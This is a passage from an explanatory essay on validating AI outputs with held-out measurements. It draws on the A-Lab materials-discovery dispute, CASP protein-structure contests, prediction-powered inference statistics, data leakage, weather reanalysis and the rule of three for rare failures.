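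Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests overstated the models' usefulness because experts write the questions. Unlike an expert, a novice often doesn't know what to ask and can't recognise a bad answer. In one task the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined as they tried the advice on living cells, while the internet group's belief that AI would have helped them grew. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

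These models are now more than a year old, and the team warns against treating its results as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. More skilled users or newer models might do considerably better. Another trial could test this, since the method does not depend on which models participants use.

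### How A-Lab reads its own results

The novices' trial tested AI, and people who did not know the group assignments judged the samples. At A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, AI also interprets the results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

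The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and computed materials. Its calculations suggested that these compounds should be stable or nearly so, and the team cross-checked them against similar calculations by Google DeepMind. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature for each target. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine. Two more machine-learning models analyzed the X-ray pattern and estimated how much of the product was the target. A-Lab moved on if the estimate was more than half; otherwise, another algorithm could propose a new recipe. The laboratory tried 355 recipes in all.

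The X-ray method is *powder diffraction*. A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms, which one can picture as a stack of parallel layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, *d* is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle at which the beam meets them. A powder contains tiny crystals facing in every direction, so a detector that sweeps around the sample records a peak at each of these angles. The positions of the peaks reveal the distances between layers, and their heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms. Chemists compare the pattern with those of known compounds, but different crystals can have almost the same pattern, and a mixture produces overlapping patterns.

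To work out what is in the powder, analysts use *Rietveld refinement*. They propose one or more crystal structures, and software computes the pattern that these would produce. The software then adjusts such things as the distance between layers, the width of the peaks and the proportions of the mixture until the computed pattern lies as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the remaining mismatch is

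R_wp = √[ Σ *w*(*y*_measured − *y*_computed)² / Σ *w* *y*_measured² ]

where *y* is the intensity at each angle and *w* gives more weight to the more certain readings. A lower score means a better fit. The method fits only the structures that somebody has proposed, so a good score for one structure doesn't rule out another that nobody tried.

### Faults in 35 of 36 successes

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the A-Lab paper on social media soon after it appeared. Leslie Schoop of Princeton then proposed a fuller analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined all 43 claimed compounds, the original 41 and two more that the A-Lab team had obtained by reworking samples by hand. In 36 cases, the target supposedly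 made up more than half of the product. The critics found faults in the analysis of 35 of these and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The computed pattern fits the measured one too poorly to mean anything | 18 |
| The structure in the fit is not the structure that the database predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
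| The identification is correct, but chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 35 because many compounds have two or three faults. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ has none, but mineralogists described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

The most common fault concerns the order of atoms in a crystal. Two crystals can contain the same elements in the same proportions, on the same arrangement of sites, but differ in whether those elements follow a regular pattern or are mixed at random. The usual stability calculations can't put a fraction of an atom on a site, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures, although real powders are often disordered. Leeman and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, which the database listed as predicted materials in ordered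 forms that nobody had seen. These materials would have been new only because of their order, so a claim to have made them needs evidence of it.

The critics call the underlying mistake a "positive testing strategy", a search only for evidence that confirms the claim. They argue that anyone who reports a new material should first try to explain the measurements with known ones, including leftover ingredients and any known compound that could form from them. If known materials explain the measurements, there is no need to propose a new one.

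### Mg₃NiO₄ as a worked example

Mg₃NiO₄ contains three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The Materials Project predicted an ordered crystal in which each metal occupies its own sites. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can also dissolve in each other in any proportion, forming a disordered crystal with the two metals scattered over the same sites. The question is which of the two the powder contained.

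The X-ray pattern can show whether the crystal is ordered. The crystal's repeating unit is about 4.20 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Laboratory X-rays commonly have a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, so Bragg's law gives θ ≈ 10.6° for layers that far apart. Instruments plot twice this angle, so an ordered crystal should produce a peak at about 21.1°. In the disordered crystal, further layers lie halfway between these layers and on average contain the same atoms, so their reflections exactly cancel the others and the peak disappears.

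The measured pattern has no such peak. Since the peak was expected from the ordered structure but not the disordered one, its absence is strong evidence against the claimed discovery. The missing peak went unnoticed because the structure file that the team used for the fit described a disordered crystal. The fit was fairly good, but to a different structure from the one predicted. According to the paper, the team tried disordered versions of a target when they suspected that disorder had caused a poor fit. This is a reasonable way to find out what a powder contains, but it can't confirm the original prediction, because the predicted structure has been changed to match the data.

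The same pattern even reveals the composition. In a mixture of this kind, the width of the repeating unit varies almost in a straight line between those of the pure ingredients, a rule known as Vegard's law. The widths are 4.214 ångströms for magnesium oxide and 4.1718 for nickel oxide, and the powder's was 4.20311. The share of nickel among the metal atoms is then

(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

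which is very close to the one in four that the recipe put in. The team had made a well-mixed powder with the intended composition. Leeman and colleagues conclude that it belongs to a series of materials that chemists have studied for many years. They add that the ordered form may still be possible by another route, and that this extra peak would make it easy to recognise.

X-rays don't always distinguish the rival structures so well. Five of the targets contain lead and antimony, and chemists had reported a disordered version of each in 1985 or 1986. For the one with tin, the computed patterns of the ordered and disordered crystals are almost identical, so the ratio of probabilities is close to 1 and the measurement can't show which one was made. Here the critics rely on the odds before the experiment, because a compound that others have made repeatedly is a better guess than one that exists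 only in a database.

The critique was also limited because its authors did not have the original measurements and had to trace the curves from the published plots. Their software did not pick out the measured points well, so they reconstructed them by adding the plotted mismatch to the plotted fit. They acknowledge that this gives poorer data than the originals and that others might improve on their fits. The poorer data matter more for the subtle cases than for a missing peak.

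### The correction of January 2026

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World, he readily agreed that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally with an *Author Correction* in *Nature* in January 2026. After refining the patterns again by hand, they reported that A-Lab had reached the right conclusion for 36 of 40 claimed successes. The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could also account for the patterns. The team removed one further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because A-Lab's training data had included it by mistake.

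The result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, instead of 41 of 58. A-Lab's own machine measured the X-ray patterns, members of the team interpreted them, and reviewers for *Nature* assessed the new interpretation. The critics' table also has 36 compounds, but they are a different set, because the critics counted products that were supposedly more than half target, including the two that people had reworked by hand. The corrected figure includes targets of any purity that A-Lab made on its own and that still counted as successes after the reanalysis.

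The new analysis meets one of the critics' main demands. The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, says the team checked whether any known compound could explain the peaks and compared its fit with the target's. It reports that in all 36 cases the team could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. But the people doing the fitting knew which compound the laboratory had been trying to make and had a stake in the result, a concern that the reviewers reduce but don't remove.

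Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the target. Under the corrected paper's rules, a disordered version is a success if it keeps the same crystal structure and overall composition. Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed regrinding or reheating by hand, therefore remains on the list. The critics consider the same powder an already known material. Both sides can agree on every peak in its diffraction pattern and still classify it differently. The team's definition may be good enough for an engineer who wants a powder with that composition, but it is too loose for testing whether the database predicts new crystals correctly.

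The word "new" is also in dispute. According to the correction, the team meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The original paper did describe the targets as new to the laboratory because they were absent from its training data, but the same sentence added that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports, as far as the team knew. That was a claim about the scientific literature, and it has not held up. The revised supplement by Szymanski and colleagues lists published reports of the same or closely related materials for 44 of the 57 targets, including a 1992 study for Mg₃NiO₄.

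Neither side compares the listed targets that have a published relative with those that don't. The team made or may have made 38 of the 44 targets with a published relative, counting the four inconclusive cases and the two that people reworked, but only 4 of the 13 without one. The numbers are small, and unreported compounds may simply be harder to make, or may not be stable at all. Still, the 63% success rate over the whole list is weak evidence of how often A-Lab would succeed with a material that is new to science.

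The quality of the fits is also unsettled. In 2024, Leeman and colleagues judged half of the earlier fits in their table to be meaningless. The team describes its new fits as satisfactory, but the 2024 paper does not cover those. An outside group could now refine the patterns without knowing the targets. For the pairs that X-rays can't tell apart, someone would have to measure the powders by another method.

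### Why the automated reading was the weak step

The team's software had trouble interpreting the X-ray patterns. Nobody in the dispute denies that the robots made the powders or that the X-ray machine worked. Other people could reinterpret the patterns because the team had kept and published them. Chemists who had never handled the samples found a missing peak from plots in a supplement alone. If A-Lab had stored only its verdicts, 41 successes and 17 failures, critics could have questioned the method but not shown where it went wrong.

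One source of trouble was a shared-cause error. A-Lab had no measured X-ray patterns for its target materials, so the team computed them from the same database that had predicted the materials. The database left out disorder, so the patterns the software used to identify a successful synthesis left it out too. Although the X-ray measurements were independent of the database, the set of materials the software could identify from them depended on it.

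The first of the two reading models was a neural network, which the team trained separately for each target on simulated patterns of known compounds and of the target itself. Its confidence came from a vote among 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections switched off at random. Such a vote can show that a pattern is hard to classify, but it doesn't protect against a gap in the training data, because all 100 versions were trained on the same patterns.

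The second model carried out the Rietveld refinement. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, the team trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. Training rewarded the model for reducing the mismatch score in few steps, and nothing in the reward encouraged it to check whether a different structure would fit as well. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the refinement was at a "completely novice human level". The corrected paper describes the automated reading as generally reliable about the main ingredient, which is the information the laboratory used to choose its next recipe, but does not claim that the software can identify everything in a mixture.

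A false reading could also prevent the experiments that might expose it. A-Lab stopped working on a target once the software decided that more than half of a product was that target, so a wrong "success" would lead to no further experiments. A wrong "failure" would at least be followed by more attempts, which might reveal the mistake. Such a laboratory could sensibly spend some of the time its robots save on trying to disprove its successes.

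People, not the software, selected the targets, searched the literature for earlier reports and decided to count disordered versions. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in either paper, told Chemistry World that the approach was very interesting and deserved a prominent publication. But she thought a knowledgeable human would have to determine what the laboratory had made until AI systems could account for atoms sharing sites.

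### Software that compares rival explanations

Some of the same researchers have since built software to address this problem. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes how it searches for every combination of known crystals that could explain an X-ray pattern. The software begins with single compounds, adds one at a time, and runs a Rietveld refinement on each promising combination. It stops adding to a combination when another compound no longer improves the fit by a set amount, or by default when it reaches five compounds. It then reports a ranked list of all the combinations that fit well, instead of only the best one.

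Dara addresses the positive testing strategy by showing competing explanations together. If a chemist hopes to have made a new blend of two oxides, Dara can show that explanation beside the less exciting one, that the powder is a mixture of the two separate oxides. When both fit about equally well, the user sees that the X-ray data are not enough to tell which is right. In one sample made from chromium and manganese oxides, Dara offered two known compounds with very similar patterns. The measured width of the repeating unit lay between theirs, which suggested a composition between the two, consistent with the ingredients.

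Fei and colleagues first tested Dara on 20 mixtures of two or three commercial powders. They had weighed out the powders themselves, so they knew the right answers without relying on X-ray analysis. With eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20 mixtures correctly, and Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 18. With two-minute scans, Dara identified 18 and Jade 16. The reference was not perfect, because in one mixture both programs found a small amount of a compound that nobody had put in and that may have formed during mixing. The researchers left it out of the scoring because their only evidence for it was the X-ray pattern.

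The second test was closer to A-Lab's real work. A-Lab's robots made 20 samples by heating pairs of ingredients, often at temperatures too low for the reaction to finish. A human expert accounted for every peak in 16 of the patterns, Dara in 15 and Jade in 7. Dara did much better than Jade, the commercial program, but these figures don't show how often it was right, because a wrong combination of crystals can also account for every peak. The expert had also seen Dara's suggestions, so Dara, like the tests in the troponin studies, had influenced the standard it was judged against. Their close agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The weighed mixtures are a better test, although an easier one.

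Dara's one additional failure shows that comparing explanations does not help if the search discards the right one early. The main compound in the sample had a small peak near 20°, so the software treated the peak there as explained and gave little priority to other crystals that could produce it. It then chose the wrong crystal form of yttrium oxide, which left the peak badly matched.

Better analysis of the same X-ray pattern can't supply information the pattern doesn't contain. Fei and colleagues designed Dara so that its results could later be combined with measurements of which elements a sample contains. Leeman and colleagues note that several chemical societies already require such measurements for any newly reported material. But these measurements usually average over the whole sample, and the average for a mixture may match none of the compounds in it. Chemists therefore try to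 make a nearly pure sample before they claim a new material, which is a much stricter standard than A-Lab's threshold of one half.

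## Held-out measurements and how many are needed

The fairest test of Dara used only 20 powder mixtures, because someone had to weigh out each one by hand. In most uses of AI, making a true measurement takes much more work than producing an output, so people measure a small fraction of what the AI produces. Premise 3 is that they measure enough for the errors to show. Whether they do depends on the number of measurements, how people choose the cases, and who has already seen the answers.

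A *held-out measurement* is a true measurement withheld from the AI and its developers until the AI's output is final. Without this precaution, an AI system can score well by repeating answers it has already seen, and even a large number of measurements won't reveal the problem.

### A blind contest for protein structures

Since 1994, structural biologists have organised a contest around held-out measurements, called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months. Laboratories tell the CASP organisers about structures they have not yet made public. The organisers release only the amino acid sequences, and research groups submit predicted structures. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer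 Structure Prediction Assessment*, they evaluate the groups blindly, using standard metrics.

The contest takes place every two years. Under the rules CASP (2026) published for the latest round, CASP17, assessors can't compete in the parts they assess, and participants must not contact them directly. Groups must also describe their methods if they want the assessors' recognition or a talk at the conference. The main safeguard is that groups submit their structures before the coordinates are published, so they can't copy the coordinates or revise their structures after seeing them.

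For a single protein, the usual score is GDT_TS. Software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures the distance between corresponding alpha carbons (each amino acid has one). According to the University of Virginia's *CASP Competitions*, the score reflects the percentage of these atoms that lie within a threshold distance of their experimental positions. The standard version averages the percentages for thresholds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If 70%, 85%, 95% and 100% of the atoms fall within these thresholds, the prediction scores 87.5 out of 100. One badly placed loop therefore lowers the score somewhat, but the rest of the protein can still score well.

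*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2024 round, CASP16. In that round, 110 groups submitted over 128,000 predictions, more than a thousand for each of the 101 experimental targets. Those few targets were still enough to show large differences between types of problem. For single proteins, the median of the best scores passed 90 in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 entered, and has risen little since. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that for most proteins, the remaining disagreement between prediction and experiment is about as small as experimental uncertainty allows.

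Other problems remained much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. For RNA molecules with no known relative to serve as a template, almost all predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods. CASP's organisers cite the 2024 results and a later contest on the website Kaggle as evidence against claims that deep learning had solved the structures of nucleic acids such as RNA. Groups also had trouble predicting how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, and they did no better after the organisers gave them the experimental structures of the complexes.

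An unpublished structure can still resemble ones in an AI system's training data. The 2024 round included sets of drug-like molecules bound to well-known proteins, and public databases already held similar complexes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues warn that this probably helped the predictions, and cite a separate benchmark in which performance fell sharply on novel complexes. A good score on these sets is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do on a new class of drug. For 2026, the organisers asked for targets without close known relatives.

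The experimental structures are also only accepted reference values. In 2024 one assessor compared the predicted and experimental structures with the original microscope data, and could suggest improvements to the experimental structures of three targets. Once predictions are this good, a disagreement may be due to an error in either structure, and someone has to check the raw measurements to find out which.

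The first accounts of CASP17 give rankings more than accuracies. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) describe several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their candidate structures. It came first in the overall score for single proteins and for complexes, including the immune complexes that most methods had predicted poorly in earlier rounds. The information came from the supercomputer centre, and the report includes no scores. A first place shows that the team beat its rivals, but every team's predictions could still be far from the experimental structures.

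CASP costs little compared with the experiments it relies on. NIH RePORTER's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists a US government grant of $638,990 for fiscal year 2023. If other years were similar, a two-year round cost about $1.3 million, or under $13,000 for each of the 101 targets in 2024. The laboratories were solving the structures anyway, so CASP mainly has to pay for organisation and comparison. The grant's project period ended on 31 May 2025. The CASP17 website still lists the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the US National Institutes of Health, as a sponsor but gives no amount.

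The contest's 2026 round drew 269 registered groups, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026). Few fields have such a supply of answers that are about to become public, so most users of AI have to pay for their own held-out measurements and learn as much as possible from a small number of them.

### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

Suppose a factory has made 10,000 metal parts, and an AI system examines a photograph of each and calls 80% of them sound. The factory could simply believe it, but the AI may be too lenient. It could instead ignore the AI, test 200 parts physically and use only those results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines the two sources. It takes the AI's average over all the parts and subtracts the AI's average error on a random sample that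 people have measured:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f* − (1/*n*) Σ (*f* − *Y*)

Here *f* is 1 if the AI calls a part sound, and *Y* is 1 if the part is sound. Both are 0 otherwise. The first sum covers all *N* parts, and the second covers the *n* parts that people tested.

Of the 200 tested parts, the AI passed 40 bad ones and failed 4 good ones. It therefore overcounted the sound parts by 40 − 4 = 36, or 18 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 80 − 18 = 62% sound.

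The 95% confidence interval, which will contain the true share in about 95 of 100 such exercises, is

estimate ± 1.96 √(σ²_error/*n* + σ²_AI/*N*)

where σ²_error is the variance of the AI's errors and σ²_AI is the variance of its verdicts. The AI was wrong on 44 of the 200 parts, so its average squared error is 0.22. Subtracting the square of the average error, 0.18², leaves a variance of 0.1876. The variance of the verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The margin is then 1.96 √(0.1876/200 + 0.16/10,000), or about 6 points, so the interval runs from about 56% to 68%.

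If the AI also passed 80% of the 200 sampled parts, then 120 of the parts it passed were sound, and so were 4 of the parts it failed. The 200 tests alone therefore also give an estimate of 62%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Adding the AI's 10,000 verdicts reduced the margin by less than a point, about as much as another 47 physical tests would have.

The method remains valid even if the AI is terrible, because the AI's verdicts enter the formula twice with opposite signs. On average, a random sample contains the same share of parts that the AI calls sound as the whole batch does. In expectation the calculation is

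E[*f*] − (E[*f*] − E[*Y*]) = E[*Y*]

and the AI's contribution cancels. For example, an AI that called every part sound would start the estimate at 100%. The tests would show that it was 38 points too generous, and the result would again be 62%, with the same margin as the tests alone. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator", as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. Their contribution is to extend the idea to many other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, without any assumption about how the AI works.

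How many tests the factory needs depends on how good the AI is. The table compares four cases, all of which assume that 62% of the parts are actually sound and that the batch is much larger than the sample.

| AI used with the tests | Margin with 200 tests | Tests needed for a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±6.7 points | about 1,010 |
| The AI in the example, wrong on 22% of parts | ±6.1 points | about 860 |
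| An AI wrong on 4% of parts, equally in both directions | ±2.9 points | about 190 |
| An AI that tosses a coin for each part | ±9.7 points | about 2,320 |

A good AI system can thus save four-fifths of the tests, but a bad enough one makes the interval wider than if the factory had ignored it. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) describes this weakness in the original method and presents a version that multiplies the AI's verdicts by a weight based on how well they track the measurements. In the example, the best weight is about 0.64, which reduces the margin to 5.7 points. The coin-tossing AI would get a weight near zero, so the factory would in effect use only the tests.

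Even a precise estimate applies only to the batch as a whole. In the sample, a quarter of the parts that the AI passed were bad, but the method doesn't show which of the untested ones are bad. The estimate may be enough to decide whether to accept the batch, but not whether to put a particular part in a bridge.

### What the correction assumes

The sample has to be random, or at least drawn in a way that the analyst can correct for. Suppose the technician tests only parts that the AI passed, because the others will be scrapped. She will find that a quarter of them are bad and subtract 25 points, which gives 55% instead of 62%. This calculation misses the good parts that the AI rejected.

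The people who make the true labels also have to work without seeing the AI's verdicts. Suppose the technician copies the AI's verdict in 30% of cases and tests the part properly in the rest. She will then miss about 30% of the AI's errors, and the correction will shrink from 18 points to 12.6. The estimate becomes 67.4%, with an interval from 62.2% to 72.6%, which just excludes the correct figure. More tests of the same kind would make this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong number. This method is therefore no better than a simpler one at removing errors that have a shared cause.

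Finally, the AI's training data must not include the sample. In their basic method, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the prediction rule is independent of the data it is applied to. If the developers train the AI on the 200 results, it may memorise them. It will then make no errors on those parts, so the correction will be zero and the estimate will be the share of the batch that the AI classifies as sound.

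### Where small samples fail

The interval formula relies on a large-sample approximation, so it can be badly wrong for small samples. Suppose the factory tests only 20 parts and finds no errors by the AI. The measured variance of the errors is zero, so the formula gives 80% with a margin of less than one point. But an AI that is wrong on one part in seven would make no errors in about 5% of random samples of that size. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that do not depend on that approximation, and a careful analyst would use one of those here.

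The adaptive version must also estimate the best weight from the same few measurements, and error in that weight can outweigh the benefit of the AI's predictions. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, for normally distributed data, the predictions improve the estimate only if their correlation with the true values exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). With 200 measurements the threshold is about 0.07, which the AI in the factory example passes with a correlation of 0.54. With 10 measurements the threshold rises to 0.35. These thresholds are only a rough guide for the factory, because pass-or-fail results are not normally distributed.

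Rare errors need much larger samples. If one part in a thousand has a dangerous flaw that the AI misses, there is an 82% chance that a random sample of 200 contains none of them. With 95% confidence, *n* tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, so the factory would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a thousand. Premise 3 is therefore fairly easy to satisfy for a lenient inspector who is wrong on a fifth of the parts, but it takes many more tests to satisfy for a rare fault that brings down a bridge.

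### How held-out data lose their value

Held-out measurements are expensive, so developers are tempted to use them more than once. Reusing them can cause *leakage*, which occurs when information about the answers reaches the AI or the people building it. Leakage can be obvious, as when test cases end up in the training data, but it is often subtle. If a hospital has several scans of each patient and puts some in the training set and others in the test set, an AI system could score well by recognising patients instead of the disease. A forecasting system can score better by using information recorded after the date of its forecast. A survey by Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 294 machine-learning papers across 17 fields.

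Held-out data can also lose their value if developers use the scores to choose between versions of an AI, even if the AI never sees the answers. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its inspection AI on the same 200 parts, and every version's true accuracy is 78%. Chance typically moves each measured accuracy by about 3 points in either direction. If the versions make unrelated errors, the highest score will be between 83% and 84% on average. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*. It grows with the number of versions the company tries, but it is smaller when the versions are similar, because they share many of their errors.

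*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measures how often this leads developers to accept an update that doesn't help. The study set aside part of each dataset as a *locked reference*, used only to judge updates after they had been built and chosen. It compared two rules for accepting an update. The naive rule picks the best of many candidate updates on one set of data and accepts it if it beats the current model on that same set. On five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates this rule accepted did not beat the current model on the locked reference.

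Sunaryono's proposed rule, BRIDGE, tests each candidate update on data that weren't used to choose it. It divides the available data into three parts, chooses a candidate using two of them and tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times to estimate how much the measured gain could vary by chance, and accepts the update only if at least 95% of the resampled gains exceed half a percentage point. With this rule, the share of false improvements among accepted updates fell to at most 1.7%.

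Larger apparent gains were more likely to be real. When the naive rule accepted a gain of half a point or less, between 38% and 64% of the updates were false improvements, compared with between 0% and 4% for gains above 2 points. Sunaryono noticed this pattern only after designing the study, but it is what one would expect from the winner's curse. A company that replaces its AI system every month to gain another fifth of a point may be responding mostly to noise.

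BRIDGE is stricter than the naive rule, so it might accept fewer bad updates simply because it accepts fewer updates. To test this, Sunaryono randomly selected the same number of updates from those the naive rule had accepted, and this selection contained more false improvements than BRIDGE's. However, the study is a preprint by one author testing his own method. He recorded his plans before each run, but not in an outside registry. He chose BRIDGE's settings using 18 datasets that reappear in one of the five collections, although the results were similar on new datasets. The design excludes leakage into the locked reference, so the figures measure only the effect of reusing data for selection, and a project that also has leakage could do worse.

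The locked reference remained reliable across many updates because its results never influenced which updates the rules accepted. If a company checks its own locked set every month and drops the versions that score badly, the set gradually becomes another selection set. CASP avoids this by using new structures in every round. A factory can do the same by testing a fresh random sample of parts, but a hospital may also have to treat some patients without using the risk score, so that the score doesn't affect the outcomes used to evaluate it.

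### When the reference is itself the output of a model

Weather forecasting has enormous amounts of held-out data, but much of it was not measured directly. Stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites cover the atmosphere unevenly, while a forecasting system needs values everywhere. Meteorologists fill the gaps with a *reanalysis*, made by running a physics-based forecasting model over past decades and continually correcting it with observations. The best-known reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Developers have trained many AI forecasting systems on ERA5, then scored them against later years of the same dataset, which they had held out.

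Leaving out those years prevents the AI from memorising the answers, but the training data and the reference still come from the same physics-based model. In its simplest form, the correction at one place is

analysis = model value + *w* × (observation − model value)

where the weight *w* is larger when the observation is more reliable than the model. Suppose the model gives 14 °C in a mountain valley, a thermometer reads 10 °C, and *w* is 0.25. The reanalysis then records 13 °C. An AI system that has learned the model's habits and forecasts 13 °C will get a perfect score, although it is wrong by 3 degrees for anyone standing next to the thermometer. Where there are no observations nearby, the reanalysis is close to the model's own value. The AI can then reproduce the model's errors without losing any points.

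The size of the problem depends on the quantity. *WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark from ground stations because reanalyses often differ substantially from observations of temperature, wind, rain and cloud near the ground, which are what most people want from a forecast. Part of the difference is harmless, because a reanalysis gives an average over a grid square tens of kilometres wide and a thermometer measures one spot, so the two can disagree even if both are correct.

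Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, used both kinds of reference to compare Pangu-Weather, an AI system from the Chinese company Huawei, with ECMWF's physics-based forecasting model. They started both systems from the same initial conditions and scored them against ECMWF's operational analysis, which combines a model with observations much as a reanalysis does, and then against weather stations. The two systems had comparable accuracy by either standard, so in this case the AI did not score well merely because it shared a model with its reference. The comparison also showed that the AI's forecasts were too smooth, grew more biased further ahead and did poorly on the intensity of tropical cyclones.

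Stations are not a random sample of the Earth's surface. Most are on land and near people, and few are in the open ocean or the polar regions. If we applied the factory's method here, using the reanalysis for a value at every place and the stations to correct it, the average error measured at the stations might be the wrong correction for the places where the reanalysis depends most heavily on its model. Balloons and research ships can provide some independent measurements there, but far fewer than a random sample of the globe would need.

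## The behaviour of deployed systems

Deployed systems produce outcomes all day without anyone arranging them, whereas weather stations and testing machines measure only what somebody decided to measure. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, drive millions of miles a week. This helps with premise 3, which requires people to measure enough outcomes for the errors to show. But an outcome counts towards the premise only if somebody can see it and recognise it as a failure.

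### What use reveals and what it hides

Deploying a system reveals faults that testers did not think to look for, because customers and strangers create situations that the test designers did not imagine. Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. A bolt that passed its test alone may corrode once it touches a different metal in a bridge. A large fleet will also encounter faults that are too rare to show up in a test. A fault that occurs once in a million trips will occur about every ten days in a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day.

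However, many failures leave no record. Even with car crashes, which are hard to miss, drivers in the United States fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those that injure someone, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A wrong answer from an AI system may leave much less evidence. Someone who asks for tax advice because she doesn't know the answer may never find out that the advice was wrong and she paid too much. A rejected job applicant may not know that an AI system read the application. A prediction can also change what people do, so that the outcome appears to confirm it.

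The failures that people do report are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the system was used. Ten complaints about a medical chatbot could be a very good record or a terrible one, depending on whether the chatbot answered a million questions or fifty.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has run *n* times without a failure. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we set this chance to 5%:

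(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*, which gave the 3,000 tests in the factory example. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests. It doesn't quite mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*, which would also depend on what we knew about the system beforehand.

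In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

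The test requires the fewest miles if nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes even more driving. With *x* deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, those would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars. A safer fleet would need even longer, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they put the cars on sale. Learning from customers' journeys instead exposes the public to whatever the tests missed, which is one argument for releasing a system in stages.

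The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the failure rate is constant. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent of each other, but every car in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software, which the company keeps changing. A bad update could make a thousand cars fail in the same way in the same week, and the miles driven before the update would have given no warning. A clean record also doesn't show how the cars would handle conditions that the fleet has never driven in, such as snow.

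### Waymo's crash record

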